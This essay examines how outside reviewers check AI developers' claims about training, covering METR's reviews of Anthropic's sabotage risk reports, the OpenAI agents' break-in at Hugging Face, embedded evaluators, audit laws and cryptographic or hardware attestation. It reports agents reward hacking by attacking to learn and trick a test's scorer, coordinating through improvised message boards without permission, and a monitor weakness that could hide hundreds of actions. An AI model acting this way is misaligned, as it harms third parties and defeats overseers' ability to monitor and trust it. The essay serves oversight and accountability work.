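In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, by which it meant harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked METR to review the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on 20 August and covered the text as of 26 October.

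Anthropic gave a small METR team redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, samples of test data, and evidence Anthropic had used to judge the model's autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several of these assumptions were about training, including one that no grader had penalised the model for reasoning about deception or reward hacking.

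The redactions covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how model generations differ, and the status of internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred and cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as the reasons.

METR was allowed to say whether it agreed with the redactions, as long as it revealed nothing confidential, and it agreed with them. It judged that publishing the removed details would plausibly help competitors and add little or nothing to safety. But it asked Anthropic to summarise one removed passage, which explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. The final report then mentioned that METR had received an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", meaning the computing power the training would have needed if the algorithms had stayed the same. METR considered these the only redactions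 that mattered to its conclusions, but it could not verify the estimate directly.

#### An answer that changed

The most useful result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Its public account of the exposure in Claude Opus 4 is therefore partly the result of a private question from an outside reviewer that hadn't seen any reward settings.

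METR relied on Anthropic to look again and report what it found, rather than learning this from the training code. To test the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview can't do much to rule out an honest mistake shared across the company.

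The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6 and shows this limit. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and asked the company more than two dozen questions. It found all five redactions reasonable, but thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one of them with little downside.

Some of the private answers concerned Anthropic's scan of its training environments for tasks that reward a model for seeking power. After seeing more of the results, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor, although the scan had failed to run on 4% of environments. The same share of Larch's 50,000 tasks would be 2,000. Anthropic staff did a basic check of the unscanned environments, which removed much of METR's remaining doubt. The public learned about the gap without anyone having to publish an environment.

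But none of METR's objections covered an error that Anthropic disclosed about a month later, which had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to reward code. A reviewer who relies on a company's answers can find only what the company knows or can be prompted to look for, so finding an error that nobody suspects requires direct access to what the graders received.

### The reports on the Hugging Face incident

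On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face the month before, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the joint team, posted a short summary the next day.

#### What OpenAI disclosed about training

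OpenAI described the main model involved as a research prototype that it never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The technical report traces part of the behaviour back to training. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, and the agent kept looking for a way around this. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents to supply it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they had an improvised message board. The research agents that set up a new board in July had been trained while the earlier board existed.

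An evaluator can use these facts to decide what to test, including how an agent behaves when a task has no honest solution and whether it contacts other agents without permission. The facts would be of little use to an attacker or a rival. OpenAI also included changes to reinforcement learning in its plan to prevent a repeat.

#### What the outside team could check

The joint team could not confirm any of this. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were both out of scope. The three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total and focused on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) adds that they did not see OpenAI's report before its release.

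They did receive about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, an unusual amount of evidence. From these they worked out that the most common reason agents joined the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. This is reward hacking, which fits OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose. But transcripts from one week in July can't show what the training in May rewarded.

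Readers who discussed the report on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected to its narrow scope. One complained that the team had to keep to seven questions, which excluded why the behaviour arose and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The team also had no access to the main model, which accounted for roughly 95% of the activity. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using the model too, and one reader suspected that OpenAI mostly wanted to protect research secrets. Another thought METR should have withdrawn publicly once it realised how much fell outside the agreed dates.

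Withdrawing would have deprived the public of the longer and more detailed of the two reports. OpenAI also invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate. Still, the complaint about scope seems right for anyone interested in training, because only OpenAI's word supports the explanation of the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had itself called for independent inquiries into how training conditions produce such motives, but this inquiry did not go that far.

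### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator, who works at a developer for weeks or months, would avoid some of these gaps by following training as it happens. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

METR and Redwood had already tried a version of this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that each sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. They examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they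 had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and only a broad summary was made public, which was probably right because details of such flaws could help an agent or an attacker evade the monitor.

#### Anthropic and Accenture

As described, Anthropic's offer gives evaluators the broader access. They could observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. They would therefore see training methods. Anthropic has named Accenture as the first evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work.

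The choice of Accenture is open to criticism because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

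#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company says assessors can receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including saved versions of a model from different points in training, source code, and training and evaluation data. Six people from Apollo will work on this for four months and will also see records of how OpenAI intervened in training. This access is enough to test a claim about what training encouraged, if OpenAI selects the right material.

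Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists reasons to doubt the assessors' independence. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams and chooses the staff they can talk to. It can refuse Apollo information to protect intellectual property, for security reasons, or because providing it isn't technically feasible. A reward design would qualify as intellectual property, so Apollo might have to judge Larch's equivalent at OpenAI without seeing how it was scored. Transluce sees only what OpenAI has approved in advance, and Goodfire has "deep access", a term nobody has defined.

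OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had asked for the kind of access an employee studying similar questions would have, ideally including training code.

#### The White House accord

In September, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to using independent external auditors. The companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, so an auditor would see training methods only if the company agreed. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

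### Audits in state law

A law could set the scope of an audit instead of leaving it to the developer. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, so it is not yet known how much of a company's training an auditor will see. Even in a mandatory audit, the auditor may have no reason to open the training code if the task is to check that the developer follows its own safety framework and that framework contains no promise about training.

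California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI developers under a state framework. The legislature was advancing the bill at about the time of METR's Hugging Face report, according to *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. How well such a body could check training claims would depend mainly on whether it could demand material or had to accept what the developer offered.

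AB 1405, also from California, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct, as introduced in 2025. Enrolment could help address conflicts of interest by discouraging auditors from flattering their clients, but it would not by itself give auditors access to the training system.

### Objections to relying on reviewers

#### Dependence on the developer

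A reviewer who publishes an unwelcome conclusion may not be invited back. One LessWrong reader raised this concern about METR and Redwood, whose access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face work, but another reader noted that, by METR's estimate, the analysis used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models at OpenAI's expense.

Reviewers do publish disagreements. METR said it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from its tests. It also reported that its 2025 review raised 6 significant issues in the first version and 3 in the last, partly because Anthropic revised its text. But the terms reviewers have had to accept vary widely and have not steadily improved.

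| Review | Control over the published text |
|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it |
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Anthropic checked it for confidential information and changed nothing |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication; METR reworded one remark about training and said so |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact; METR stated that no unmarked removal was important to its conclusions |
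| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | OpenAI could redact; the reviewers could not disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR says it wants to limit such control to redactions, with no general veto. That would help, but the company would still choose the reviewer and the scope of the review. Only a regulator with its own powers, or a law that sets the minimum access, would remove that dependence on the company.

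#### Too much material to read

A small team cannot read everything a modern training run produces. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the team delegated much of its reading to AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

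A reviewer of training environments would face the same problem, since an AI reader might accept a faulty grader's own description of what it checks. Narrow claims are easier to check than broad ones. A person can check whether a grader received the reasoning by reading a sample of the text it was sent, but checking the claim that "our environments do not reward cheating" requires understanding each task. Developers and reviewers would therefore do well to state training claims in a form that can be tested on a sample.

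#### Leaks

Reuters has reported that companies worry evaluators working on site could carry secrets to rivals. The worry is reasonable because the same few organisations review competing developers. METR, for instance, has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The precautions are fairly ordinary. In the OpenAI pilot, staff accompanied the researchers, who used devices that never left the premises. Anthropic at first shared its unredacted report with only a small group within METR. These measures protect documents better than ideas, because a researcher who has read a clever reward design will remember it. Reviewers could agree to wait before joining a competitor. The EU has a related rule, which requires outside experts in its proceedings to report such moves. For most training claims, though, the reviewer needs to remember only the result of the check.

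#### Taking the reviewer's word

When a review is confidential, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. METR published the questions in its 2025 checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. One question asked whether graders had penalised certain kinds of reasoning. The outcome appears elsewhere in the text, where METR mentions that there had been such pressure "to a limited extent".

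Reviewers can reduce how much readers have to trust them by showing their work. For a later Anthropic report, METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed after the company responded. A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, praises the whole arrangement as a way to report risks without leaking sensitive information. This works well for readers who regard METR as competent and honest, but those who trust neither the company nor its chosen reviewer need a different kind of evidence.

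### Proofs that don't reveal the method

#### A cryptographic proof of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh, Christodoulos Pappas, Jonathan Katz and Dimitrios Papadopoulos published in 2024, applies the idea to training. It lets a developer prove that a model came from a particular set of data by a stated procedure, while keeping the model and the data secret. For Larch, it would work like this:

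1. The company publishes a commitment to its training data and to Larch's starting weights. A commitment is a short string that hides the material but fixes it, so the company can't later swap in different data.
2. It carries out one training step. It takes a small batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights, and changes them.
3. It produces a proof that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed data by the stated rule.
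4. It repeats this for the next step. Each new proof also confirms that the previous proof was valid, so one short proof eventually covers the whole run.
5. A checker verifies the last proof and compares the final commitment with that of the model the company sells.

The proof in step 3 can be short because the checker doesn't redo the calculation. The company expresses the calculation as polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at 3 points at most. If the checker picks a point at random from a billion billion possibilities, a false polynomial has at most a 3 in a billion billion chance of passing.

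Checking a proof of training takes far less time than producing one. The largest model in the Kaizen tests was VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and checking it took about 130 milliseconds, however long the training had run.

Xiaomi's larger model has around a trillion parameters, 100,000 times as many. If proving time grew in proportion, proving a single step on 16 examples would take nearly three years. This estimate is crude because the two networks are built differently, and more machines and better methods would shorten the time. But a full training run has many thousands of steps on far larger batches, so a scheme like this is still far from being able to verify how a frontier agent was trained.

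Even with unlimited computing power, this scheme could not prove that no grader read Larch's reasoning. Each attempt's score would enter the calculation as committed data, so the proof would show that the company had used the scores correctly, but not how a grader arrived at them. The company could extend the proof to the grader's program, which would take more computation. It still could not prove that the grader rewards real repairs, because a run full of copied answers would also produce a valid proof.

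#### Attestation by secure hardware

In attestation, a chip provides evidence of which program it is running. Nvidia has offered a version of this in its data-centre chips since the H100. Larch's maker could let a reviewer read, in confidence, the short program that strips out the agent's reasoning before passing an attempt to the grader. The reviewer would record the program's digital fingerprint, a string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. Whenever the program loaded, the chip would calculate the fingerprint and sign it with a key the manufacturer had built in. The reviewer could then confirm remotely that the same program was still running.

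This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof because the chip mostly runs the program itself, so it could work for large models. It also addresses the claim that Kaizen leaves out. It would have detected a change to the stripping program, but not a flaw that was already there when the reviewer read it. The guarantee covers only the machines that take part. If the company also trained Larch on other chips, a grader there could have read everything, and the signatures would look the same. To rule that out, the reviewer would need to know the total computing used to train the model, which is itself sensitive.

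Attestation also assumes that nobody has tampered with the chip, but the company under review keeps the chip in a building it owns. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the signing keys from machines with current Intel and AMD processors, which would let an attacker forge the signatures. A reviewer who relies on attestation would therefore still want somebody to inspect the machines.
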